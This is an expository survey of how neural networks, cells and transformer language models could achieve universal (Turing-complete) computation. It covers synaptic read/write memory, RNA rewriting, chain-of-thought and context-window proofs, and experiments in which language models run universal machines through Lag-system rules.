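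A write has to replace the old symbol without disturbing the other addresses. If activity is simplified to values of +1 and −1, the learning rule for one register neuron is

w ← w + (y − w·x) x / N

Here x is the address pattern, N is the number of neurons in it, w is the list of connection strengths, and y is the value to store. The product w·x is the value the neuron would currently read at that address, so the rule corrects the difference between this old value and the new one. DeltaNet uses the same kind of correction.

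Take two addresses with the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Operation | Connections afterwards | Value read at address 1 | Value read at address 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write +1 at address 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | +1 | 0 |
| Write −1 at address 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Write −1 at address 1 | −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last write changes each affected connection by the same amount, but address 2 still reads correctly because the two address patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 0. Katz and colleagues proved that with orthogonal address patterns, the rule always returns the latest value written to an address, however many writes there have been.

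Two more regions act as the controller. They open and close gates that determine where activity can flow and which connections can change. For each instruction, the controller first uses the line number to retrieve the instruction and increases the line number by one. If the instruction writes to memory, the controller then opens the gate that allows learning between the address region and the chosen register. Katz and colleagues calculated the controller's weights once, from the list of possible instructions, so the same controller runs every program.

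To simulate a Turing machine, the network uses its data memory as the tape and stores the machine's state and the symbol under the head in two registers. The program has a branch for each combination of state and symbol. In the increment machine's program, the branch for 1 writes 0, moves the head back and jumps to the start of the program.

Every Turing machine has a program like this, but any given network has a limited tape, because a region of N neurons has room for only N orthogonal patterns and so only N reliable addresses. Katz and colleagues therefore claim that the network can simulate any Turing machine only in the limit, as the regions grow without bound. A universal machine's program could stay the same as the data memory grew, but the network would have to be constructed again, because each address is a pattern across a whole region and adding neurons changes every address. The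 construction follows a fixed recipe and needs no training examples, but the result is again a series of machines, not a single universal one.

The design works well at fixed sizes. In one test, the network read lists of 10 to 40 letters and reproduced them. One neuron per pattern, with the total rounded up to a power of two, was enough for orthogonal patterns, but random patterns needed about 20 neurons each, and sometimes more. The network also ran randomly generated programs of up to 512 lines, and its registers matched those of a conventional simulator at every step when the regions were large enough.

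This answers the claim that connection strengths cannot serve as an addressable read/write memory, but it leaves open whether real synapses do so. Katz and colleagues say their machine is not a faithful model of the brain. Its rule requires each neuron to compare its total input with a target value and adjust every connection exactly, in one step. They do consider the flow of information plausible, because signals can travel in both directions within a neuron's branches. The machine also cannot write its own programs, so people must supply them.

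### Computing with RNA

Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, suggests that the missing memory could be RNA inside cells. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and a cell can lengthen the chain by adding units, so the memory could grow during a computation.

The proposal uses combinatory logic, a system in which programs and data are both strings, and a few rewriting rules can compute anything that a Turing machine can:

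- K x y becomes x
- C x y z becomes x z y
- W x y becomes x y y
- B x y z becomes x (y z)

For example, C K a b becomes K b a, which becomes b, so C K is a small program that picks the second of two items. A separate enzyme in the cell could carry out each rule. The enzyme for K, for instance, would recognise a short sequence that stands for K, cut the strand at fixed places nearby, and join the remaining pieces.

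Each letter in these rules can stand for a long expression in parentheses, so the enzyme has to find where the expression ends. If complementary RNA sequences represent the opening and closing parentheses, they stick together and the strand folds into a loop. The enzyme can then treat the base of the loop as a single item.

W requires copying, which is harder because many animals lack a dedicated enzyme for making RNA from RNA. Akhlaghpour avoids copying RNA by having the cell keep producing the same strands from its DNA, as cells already do. Each strand carries an address, and other strands can refer to it with a matching sequence. In a simulation, two such strands, 2,518 and 202 units long, were enough to add numbers of any size.

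The chemistry may be too slow for thought. Adding two numbers takes on the order of 10,000 cuts and joins. The cell's splicing machinery needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and one join, so 10,000 operations done one after another would take more than a day, but an average RNA molecule has a half-life of about seven hours. Many operations could run in parallel, and cells might copy results into more durable DNA, but evidence that healthy adult neurons make such copies is disputed. RNA strands can also fold in more than one way, and a wrong fold would put the parentheses in the wrong places.

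Akhlaghpour shows that cells could in principle contain a universal computer built from fairly familiar parts. The argument that evolution has probably produced one is that universality would be useful and easy to achieve. That is a reason to look for such a computer, but weak evidence that one exists.

### The evidence for molecular memory

Memory could be molecular even if cells do not compute with RNA. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*. Fear memories in rodents can return after researchers chemically reverse the strengthening of the synapses involved. Some memories survive metamorphosis in insects, or regrowth of the entire head in flatworms. Researchers have also transferred simple memories between sea slugs, and between worms, apparently through RNA.

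These results count against the view that synaptic strength is the only store, which Mace and colleagues call unproven. But a memory that outlasts a change in synaptic strength might be stored in the pattern of which neurons connect to which, rather than in molecules. The transfer experiments are more direct evidence for molecular storage, but they involve only simple memories. To use molecules as a tape, a cell must be able to write an arbitrary sequence and read it back, which is far more demanding.

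Gershman suggests that both stores exist. Molecules inside the cell would hold facts about how the world works, and synapses would hold the settings the brain uses to interpret what it senses. Mace and colleagues also allow for several stores, which might differ between species or kinds of memory.

To make the case for molecular memory, researchers would have to find how molecules encode information. For instance, they might show that a particular molecule changes when an ant learns a distance, and that editing the molecule changes how far the ant walks by a predictable amount. Akhlaghpour's theory also predicts that cells rewrite RNA into sequences that differ radically from the DNA it came from. The theory would be wrong if researchers could replace most of the DNA that does not code for proteins with random sequences without impairing development or thought.

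Those who think synapses store memories would have to show that real synapses can change value after a single event, keep the new value for years, make it available to different computations and discard it when the facts change. Either kind of store could do all this and still be fixed in size. To be universal without external storage such as paper, the brain would also have to add storage during a computation, or have a design that could use more storage without being rebuilt.

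## How can a transformer that writes out its steps simulate any Turing machine?

A language model can use its own output as a tape, much as a person can use paper. The model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or some other symbol) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it reads to produce the next. The intermediate steps it writes before its final answer are called its chain of thought. Unlike a person with a pencil, the model can't erase and can only add to the end of the text, so it isn't obvious how the text could serve as a read/write memory.

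### What a single pass can do

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and usually its position. The vectors go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions to each position, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

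Attention is the key-value lookup described earlier, with trained weights that produce the keys, values and queries. If position i has the query qᵢ, and each position j up to i has the key kⱼ and the value vⱼ, then position i receives

Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

where the second sum runs over all positions l up to i. This is softmax attention. Many proofs replace it with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, or equal shares if several positions tie.

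A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps. A transformer with 50 layers takes 50 sequential steps whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A recurrent network, by contrast, makes one update per token, and each update can build on the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, recall that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If some widely believed conjectures hold, such a transformer cannot imitate every finite automaton or decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers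 without chain of thought are consistent with this limit.

Transformers can still do some things that no finite automaton can. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) showed that, with exact arithmetic, a transformer can recognise the strings with more a's than b's. It can compare large counts in one round, but it has too few rounds for a long chain of dependent steps. Chain of thought adds rounds, because each new token requires another pass through the network.

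### The history as a tape

Pérez and colleagues solved the problem of overwriting by having the transformer write a log of the simulated machine's steps instead of storing the tape. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves. Together with the input, this log determines what each cell holds. A cell holds the last symbol the machine wrote there. If the machine has never written to it, it still holds its input symbol or a blank.

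The increment machine never returns to a cell it has changed, so it would test only the second case. If, instead of halting, it goes back to the last digit and adds one again, forever, it needs two states.

- In the carry state, on 1, write 0 and move left.
- In the carry state, on 0 or a blank, write 1, move right and enter the return state.
- In the return state, on 0, leave it and move right.
- In the return state, on a blank, leave it, move left and enter the carry state.

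With 1011 in cells 1 to 4, the transformer writes the following tokens.

| Step | Head over cell | Last write to that cell | Symbol there | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none, so input | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 2 | 3 | none, so input | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 3 | 2 | none, so input | 0 | return, 1, right |
| 4 | 3 | step 2 | 0 | return, 0, right |
| 5 | 4 | step 1 | 0 | return, 0, right |
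| 6 | 5 | none, no input | blank | carry, blank, left |
| 7 | 4 | step 5 | 0 | return, 1, right |
| 8 | 5 | step 6 | blank | carry, blank, left |
| 9 | 4 | step 7 | 1 | carry, 0, left |

After step 3, the tape recorded in the log is 1100, binary for twelve, and after step 7 it is 1101, or thirteen. By step 9, the log contains three writes to cell 4. Attention has to select the write from step 7, because the zeros written in steps 1 and 5 are out of date.

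Pérez and colleagues used the original transformer, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough. The first decoder layer applies the machine's rules, the second computes which cell the head is on, and the third retrieves the symbol last written there. For a machine with Q states and G symbols, each vector needs 2Q + 4G + 11 numbers, which comes to 49 for the 15-state universal machine.

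The proof relies on hard attention and exact fractions. Pérez and colleagues also showed why they could not fix the precision. Without information about positions, their transformer responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input. It cannot tell a from aa, so it cannot check whether the number of a's is even. If every number has a fixed number of digits, there are only finitely many position labels, so adding them to the tokens only enlarges the alphabet, and the same argument applies.

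### Finding the head

The tape head's position is the sum of its moves, counting a move to the left as −1 and a move to the right as +1, but attention computes averages. After the moves left, left and right, equal attention to all three gives −1/3 instead of the sum, −1. Dividing by a different number at each step makes positions hard to compare, since the same cell might appear as −1/3 after three steps and −1/5 after five.

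Merrill and Sabharwal dealt with this by using layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales vectors to a fixed length. They combine the average x with y, the average of a single 1 over the same number of steps, and form

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

Both (−1/3, 1/3) and (−1/5, 1/5) become (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2), so the result doesn't depend on the number of steps. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 otherwise. Attention can therefore use them as queries and keys.

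The scores for neighbouring cells quickly approach 1, however, as the cell numbers increase. The score is 0.949 for cells 1 and 2, but for cells 100 and 101 it differs from 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so ordinary 32-bit numbers can't distinguish it from 1. The precision has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds a constant number of bits. This is far less precision than Siegelmann and Sontag's network needs, because a neuron in the transformer stores only a position on the tape instead of the tape's contents.

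Merrill and Sabharwal also removed the encoder, which brings the proof closer to most current language models, which have only a decoder. They still needed hard attention, a slightly more general form of normalisation, and a rule that a position cannot attend to itself.

### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate t tokens of chain of thought on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The length of the chain therefore works much like running time.

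| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that need about log n cells of working memory |
| about n | everything a finite automaton can, and possibly more |
| about n² | also whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

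For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a chain that short would help with. The entries for n and more depend on the conditions of their construction. With no limit on the number of tokens it writes, the transformer can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs.

### Softmax attention and counting

Real transformers use softmax, which always gives some weight to every position and so cannot read a single token from the log exactly. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to find a particular token by simulating a counter machine, whose memory is a few numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can do everything a Turing machine can.

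Each token stands for the rule that the counter machine has just applied. Every rule changes each counter by a fixed amount, so the transformer can calculate a counter's value from how often each rule appears in the text. Because the order of the tokens doesn't matter, the transformer can use averaging for this calculation, although averaging made it harder to find the head.

One of their examples checks whether a string has an even number of a's. The transformer writes a token T as long as

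(number of a's) − 2 × (number of T's)

is above zero, and accepts when the result is exactly zero. For abab, the value starts at 2. One T brings it to 0, and the transformer accepts. For abaa, it goes from 3 to 1 to −1. No rule covers −1, so the transformer rejects the string.

Counting is enough when the order of the input doesn't matter, or when all the a's come first, then all the b's, and so on. It fails for palindromes, which depend on the order of the letters. Jiang and colleagues therefore added relative positional encodings, which adjust attention according to the positions of the two tokens. Their encoding takes the current length of the text in binary, ignores the digits up to and including the first 0, and uses each 1 after that to select a position in the input.

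In the input bab, the only a is in position 2, so the pattern for a is 010. The first suitable length is 18, which is 10010 in binary. The transformer writes filler tokens until the text has 18 tokens, then writes a marker. It does the same for b, whose pattern is 101, and stops at 21, which is 10101 in binary. Together, 18 and 21 encode the whole input, including its order, so the counter machine can start from them.

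This method is far too slow to be practical. An input of 100 letters needs a text of at least 2¹⁰¹ tokens, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, before the computation begins. Counter machines can also take exponentially longer than Turing machines. The theorem still shows that softmax does not rule out universality. Jiang and colleagues also found that an idealised learner can extend programs of this counting type to longer inputs, and that relative positions mattered in their training runs.

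### Low precision

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, returned to the log of machine steps and made it work with softmax and coarse rounding. Their transformer avoids storing long numbers by spreading the binary digits of a position over many neurons, and almost every value inside it is −1, 0 or 1.

The transformer writes out the head's position in binary after every r steps of the simulated machine, where r is the number of binary digits needed to represent any position. To find the head at a later step, it reads the last recorded position and adds the few moves made since, one per layer. It then uses binary search to find the most recent write to the cell under the head, which takes another r layers. With r = 20, the text can have about a million tokens.

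Softmax approximates hard attention when the best score is well above the rest. For n tokens and a gap of β between the best score and the next, their attention weights differ by at most 2n exp(−β) in total. With a million tokens and a gap of 20, that is about 0.004. In earlier proofs the gap shrinks as the text grows, as it did for cells 100 and 101, so the network's weights would have to grow enormous to restore it. Here the possible scores stay well apart. An extra feed-forward step also rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, which stops errors from building up. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would be precise enough for about 10³⁸ tokens.

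In exchange, the number of layers and the width of the vectors must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the computation's length, so a computation of a billion tokens needs a larger transformer than one of a million.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether growth in precision or in the number of layers matters in practice by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. A model with six layers did badly on puzzles that needed very long chains of thought. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem. This result fits their theorem better than the theorems in which precision grows, but it comes from a single task, and the theorems are not about training.

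### Summaries

In all the proofs so far, the transformer may have to look back over the entire log, so its context window (the text it can read in one step) must be as long as the computation. This is wasteful for a machine that runs for a million steps on a tape of 100 cells.

In summarised chain of thought, the transformer periodically writes out the machine's full tape, state and head position. It then discards everything before the summary and continues from there. Summarising after every step would mean copying the whole tape each time, while summarising too rarely would let the log grow long. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore make the number of steps between summaries proportional to the length of a summary. The context window then grows only with the space the machine uses, while the total number of tokens still grows in proportion to its running time. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues had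 proved a similar result in 2025 for transformers with hard attention and growing precision.

### The window as a queue

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, kept the precision, the number of layers and the number of weights all fixed. They simulated a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and uses it, along with the current state, to determine what to add at the back and which state to enter.

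A context window of fixed length behaves like a queue, because the oldest token drops out when a new one enters. For example, adding one to the binary number 1011 starts with the window holding 1101, the same digits with the lowest first.

| Window | State | Oldest digit | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | carry | 1 | 0, carry |
| 1010 | carry | 1 | 0, carry |
| 0100 | carry | 0 | 1, copy |
| 1001 | copy | 1 | 1, copy |
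| 0011 | copy | | |

Read from right to left, the final window is 1100, or twelve. (A marker for the end of the number, left out here, would tell the machine when to stop.)

At each step, the transformer needs only the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. One layer with a single attention head, which performs a single lookup, is enough to provide both. The positional encoding marks the newest position in the window with a 1, the oldest with a 2 and all the others with a 0, so hard attention always selects the oldest token once the window is full. The newest token's own vector supplies the state. The feed-forward network contains the Post machine's table of rules. If the states take c bits to write down, each vector has only c + 8 numbers.

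A queue can also imitate a tape whose head moves left and right, but the machine must cycle through the whole queue to move back one cell. So to simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps on s cells, the transformer may have to write on the order of t × s tokens. A million steps on a thousand cells could take about a billion tokens.

Li and Wang also proved that the length of the window determines exactly what such transformers can do. For any window length s(n) that is at least the input length n, and ignoring constant factors,

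WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

Transformers of constant size with a window of length s(n) can solve the same yes-or-no problems as Turing machines with s(n) tape cells. The queue construction proves that the transformers can solve every problem the Turing machines can. Conversely, a Turing machine can keep the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and recalculate each new token from them, so it can solve every problem the transformers can.

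This makes a large difference for some problems. Solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, takes space only polynomial in the size of the puzzle, but most researchers believe that the time can be far greater. A window that had to hold the full history would be impractically long.

If the simulated machine is universal, a single set of weights can run any program given in the prompt. Giving it more memory requires only lengthening the window and moving the mark for the oldest position, which is almost as good as adding blank tape. But someone has to choose the window length in advance, and no procedure can compute how much space an arbitrary program will need. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with finite precision is Turing-complete.

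### Reducing the number of steps

Most of the slowdown in Li and Wang's construction comes from going all the way round the queue. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses many queues of different sizes. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, two stacks represent each tape. Li and Wang build each stack from several levels of queues, with the symbols nearest the head in the smallest one. When a level fills, half of its contents moves to the next, larger level. Going round a large queue is slow but seldom necessary, so the average slowdown is small.

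To simulate a Turing machine with k tapes, the transformer writes on the order of

s^(6k/K)

tokens per machine step, where K is the number of layers multiplied by the number of attention heads in each. With two tapes and K = 24, the exponent is 1/2, so a million cells would cost about a thousand tokens per step instead of a million, leaving out constant factors. Li and Wang note that K is in the thousands for modern language models. With K = 6,000 the factor stays below 2 for any memory that could physically exist. Each position also needs to attend only to a few earlier ones at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens back, although these distances depend on s.

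A Turing machine runs most programs inefficiently because its head has to travel to each cell it uses. An ordinary computer goes straight to an address, and attention lets a transformer do the same. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that writes out pairs of an address and a value. To read an address, it looks up the latest pair with that address. A program of t instructions on an input of length n then takes about t × log²(n + t) tokens, whereas going through a Turing machine can take about t². This method needs vectors that get wider for longer computations. Alternatively, the precision can grow, but then the transformer also needs an extra recurrent layer or must pass vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next.

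### Universality without positions

Li and Wang's construction relies heavily on its positional encoding, which points directly at the oldest token. Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, showed that a transformer can work without one. Without positional encoding, the transformer can measure only how many tokens of each kind are in a single window. But as the window moves, the change in these counts reveals which token has just left.

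The transformer can identify the symbol that drops out of its window by tracking only whether the count of each symbol is odd or even. For example, the queue 1, 1, 0, 1 contains three 1's and one 0, so both counts are odd, and the transformer has recorded this in its newest token. When the front symbol drops out, the window holds 1, 0, 1. The number of 0's is still odd but the number of 1's is now even, so the missing symbol was a 1. The transformer then applies the Post machine's rule for 1.

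Attention gives each symbol's share of the window rather than its count, so Li, Mao and Teng keep exactly one marker token there to recover the counts. In a window of m tokens, the marker's share is 1/m, and dividing any other symbol's share by 1/m gives its count. All the attention scores are 0, so softmax weights every token equally and the proof doesn't need hard attention.

Their window can also grow during the computation. Every token carries a bit that determines whether the oldest token leaves when a new one arrives. If it stays, the window gets one position longer. The length therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance, which removes the main weakness of Li and Wang's proof. However, the precision needed to tell odd from even grows in proportion to the logarithm of the window's length. Li, Mao and Teng suggest that a different way of computing parity might avoid this, but they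 leave this open.

### Looped transformers

A transformer can also get more rounds without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly on the same positions. In this looped transformer, each round rewrites the vectors from the round before. The vectors therefore serve as read/write memory, and the network doesn't have to search a log for the latest value. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that about log n rounds are enough for a transformer to imitate any finite automaton or decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Li and Wang note that a transformer with a fixed number of layers instead needs a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to n.

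But looping gives a transformer more computing time without giving it more memory. An input of n tokens gives n vectors, and at fixed precision these hold an amount of information proportional to n, however many rounds the network runs. Pérez and colleagues discussed the same problem for the Neural GPU, an earlier network that repeatedly rewrites a grid as long as its input. Adding empty positions to the input provides more memory, but a program's memory needs are not known beforehand. Pérez and colleagues instead proved the Neural GPU Turing-complete by letting its numbers have unlimited precision. A looped transformer would likewise need higher-precision numbers or a way to add positions as it runs.

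### What each proof lets grow

A transformer that writes out its steps is a finite automaton if its window and precision are fixed, so every proof must let the window, the precision or both grow. The table gives the approximate growth, ignoring constant factors, for a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells, where t and s are at least the length of the input. The precision figures for the older proofs come from Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, which estimates them where the original proofs did not specify them.

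| Proof | Window | Bits of precision | Tokens written | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | t | log t | t | nothing |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | t | log t | t | nothing |
| Jiang and colleagues | exponential in t | t | exponential in t | nothing |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full log | t | log log t | t | layers and width, with log t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | s | log log s | t | layers and width, with log s |
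| Li and Wang, one queue | s | fixed | t × s | positional encoding |
| Li and Wang, many queues | s | fixed | t × s^(6k/K) | positional encoding |
| Li, Mao and Teng | s | log s | t × s | nothing |

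## Is a single deployed language model universal?

A deployed language model has fixed weights, precision and context length, so by itself it is a finite automaton. A universal system built on one must keep its unlimited memory outside the model, and what the system can compute depends on the context manager, the procedure that selects the model's input text at each step.

### One fixed system or a growing family

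Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer, which takes the tokens in its context window and assigns a probability to every possible next token. D is the decoding rule, which picks one, usually the most probable. C is the context manager, which stores a text of any length, passes at most N tokens of it to the transformer, and updates the text after each new token. All three stay the same for every input, and only the stored text may grow.

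Most of the theorems in the previous section concern a family of models rather than a single model. The window or precision grows with the computation, so a longer input gets a larger model. Cui and colleagues compare such a family to Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of input wires. A circuit that adds 8-bit numbers cannot add 9-bit numbers. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine solves a yes-or-no problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n some circuit with about T(n)² gates solves it too. This result does not make any single circuit universal. In their view, the theorems about growing transformers are useful because they likewise show how large a model must be, but they do not establish Turing completeness.

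Comparing these transformers to a family of circuits is a little harsh, because circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, whereas Pérez and colleagues, and Merrill and Sabharwal, use the same weights for every length and let only the context window and the numerical precision grow. Lengthening the window is much like giving a Turing machine more blank tape, though increasing the precision is not. In a deployed model, neither can grow, because the developer fixes both in advance.

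### What different context managers allow

The definition of a context manager is broad enough to make universality trivial. If the manager can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the transformer does. Cui and colleagues therefore consider only simple managers. These have a constant amount of working memory besides the stored text, and they can change that text only in small, fixed ways, such as deleting the first token or adding one at the end.

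A summarising manager feeds the input into the window until the window is nearly full, has the transformer write a short summary, and replaces the text with the summary before reading on. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex have commands that work roughly like this. The resulting system is still a finite automaton. Cui and colleagues prove this by describing a Turing machine that simulates the system while reading the input once, from left to right. The machine needs space for the contents of the window and for calculating the next token, and neither amount depends on the length of the input. So the system cannot recognise palindromes or check binary sums of every length. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries avoid this limit only because the summaries and the window grow with the tape.

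An appending manager keeps everything in one string. The transformer reads the first N tokens, and the manager adds the new token at the end and deletes the first one. Ordinary decoding also adds tokens at the end, but the model reads the newest text and loses tokens that drop out of its window. With an appending manager, the model reads from the front, so it eventually reads every token.

Each step adds one token and deletes one, so the string never changes length. A Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input's length can therefore imitate the system. The system can also imitate any such machine, even with a window of two tokens, so it can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in space proportional to the input's length. These include recognizing palindromes and checking binary sums, but not every computable problem.

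For the converse, Cui and colleagues had to show that a transformer can act as any table that maps two tokens to one. Their transformer has one layer with two attention heads. If the tokens a and b differ, one head returns 0.73a + 0.27b and the other returns 0.27a + 0.73b. The feed-forward network undoes this mixing, since 1.58 times the first result minus 0.58 times the second is exactly a. It then works as a lookup table, using one neuron for each possible pair to select the right output.

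If the transformer can add up to two tokens per step, the string can grow and the system becomes universal. The model can still produce one token at a time if the manager calls it twice on the same text, using a control token to select the first or second half of the answer, and deletes the front token only after both calls.

| What the manager does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | at most a finite automaton |
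| Reads from the front, appends one token | a Turing machine with space proportional to the input |
| Reads from the front, appends up to two tokens | any Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an unlimited memory | any Turing machine |

### A language model as a processor

The last entry in the table comes from *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), which used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory that stores values under names, and used them together to run the 15-state universal machine. The memory has an entry for each tape cell and one for the position of the head.

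1. A short program fetches the prompt for the machine's current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model replies with the next state, the symbol to write and an instruction to add or subtract one from the head's position.
3. The program makes these changes in the memory and starts again.

In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right. It enters state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The prompt gives the reply for 0, then a condition that replaces it with the reply for 1 if the symbol equals 1. The model must evaluate the condition and copy the right reply.

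The table has 30 entries, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right reply each time. Every prompt starts with worked examples that include 13 of the 29 cases with their answers. In the other 16, the model had to apply the pattern to a condition it had not seen.

The surrounding program stores the tape, finds the right cell and does the arithmetic on the head's position, which can be a number of any size. Schuurmans kept the program's text processing simple enough for a finite automaton, so the universality doesn't come from that processing. The model contributes a table of 30 entries. Some other models failed at this, and this one could not reliably handle conditions with an "else" branch. Schuurmans couldn't get a universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols to work without adding extra states, because it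 needs three conditions per state.

### Lag systems

In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues removed the external memory and its program by using a Lag system, a type of rewriting system that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. Each rule pairs a short sequence of symbols with a reply. If the sequence matches the front of the string, the system adds the reply to the end and deletes the first symbol. An appending manager with a deterministic language model does the same.

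A Lag system has no memory besides its string, so Schuurmans and colleagues attach the state of the Turing machine's controller to the symbol under the head. The string then represents a ring of tape cells, one of which is marked. A window of two symbols makes it easy to move the mark left. In the example below, a capital letter shows the mark.

| String | Symbols read | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|
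| a b C d | a b | a |
| b C d a | b C | B |
| C d a B | C d | c |
| d a B c | d a | d |
| a B c d | | |

When the system rewrites b, it reads the next symbol, which has the mark, so it adds the mark to b. It then removes the mark from c.

Moving right is much harder. The system reads each symbol together with its right-hand neighbour and rewrites only the left one, so information can travel only to the left. To reach d, the mark must go almost all the way round the ring and stop there. A fast signal circles the ring repeatedly, and a slow signal advances one cell for each lap of the fast one. When the slow signal arrives just to the right of the starting cell, the starting cell detects it and sends a final signal round the ring to fix the mark there.

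For a string of n symbols, a machine step to the left takes 2n updates, while a step to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 1,000 symbols, a left step takes 2,000 updates and a right step takes roughly a billion. Li and Wang's transformer needs only about one pass through its queue per step, because its window includes both ends.

Only one type of rule needs a reply of two symbols. When the head reaches the marker at the end of the tape, the system writes a blank followed by a new end marker, which lengthens the string by one. The system could never gain memory without these rules, which make up 16 of the 2,027 rules in the translation of the 15-state machine.

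Schuurmans and colleagues call the language model "unaided" in this set-up. It gets no help with the computation, but the string outside its window is still an external memory, and something has to store it and move the window. They also concede that this way of decoding might seem peculiar, since the model learned to continue the text in its window, whereas here its output is added to the end of the string, outside the window.

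### Checking every rule

A finite test can prove that computations of any length are correct, because at every step the model receives the same system prompt followed by two symbols. If it replies correctly to each pair that has a rule, then every step is correct, and by induction so is the whole computation. This is stronger evidence than a high score on a sample of problems.

The proof applies only to the model tested, and Google has since retired the Gemini models Schuurmans and colleagues used. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the check with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a Meta model with public weights. Their Lag system is a little smaller, with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols, and 14 of the rules have two-symbol replies. An automated search wrote the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the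 model got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

The prompt contains the full list of rules, so the model only has to find the right one and copy its result, which is all a universal machine's controller needs to do.

One check per rule is enough only if the same prompt always gets the same reply. Lewandowski and colleagues always chose the most probable token and fixed the random seeds, but parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which may change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Even very rare errors would matter, because a single machine step to the right on a string of 1,000 symbols takes about a billion calls.

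Lewandowski and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language models' failures at reasoning tasks "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations", and that a suitable prompt always exists but the user has failed to find it. The proof guarantees a prompt for a model that runs in a particular loop, with the problem encoded for a tiny universal machine and the answer in the same code. It doesn't guarantee that the model can solve a problem stated in English in a single reply. A model that answers immediately is limited to what it can compute in a single pass, whatever the prompt.

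### Universality without training

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. Because such a network cannot follow a prompt, they instead trained a codebook that assigns each symbol of the Lag system a list of numbers. The network receives the codes for two symbols and produces a new list, which is rounded to the nearest code. The codebook is correct if this code represents the right output for every rule.

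The codebook was trained by gradient descent on all 1,857 rules at once, while the network's random weights stayed frozen. The networks tested were an attention network, a recurrent network and a network that adjusts its own weights as it reads, each with 30 different random starts. With codes of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that worked for all the rules, some after only about 1,000 training steps. Below a certain size, which depended on the architecture, training failed.

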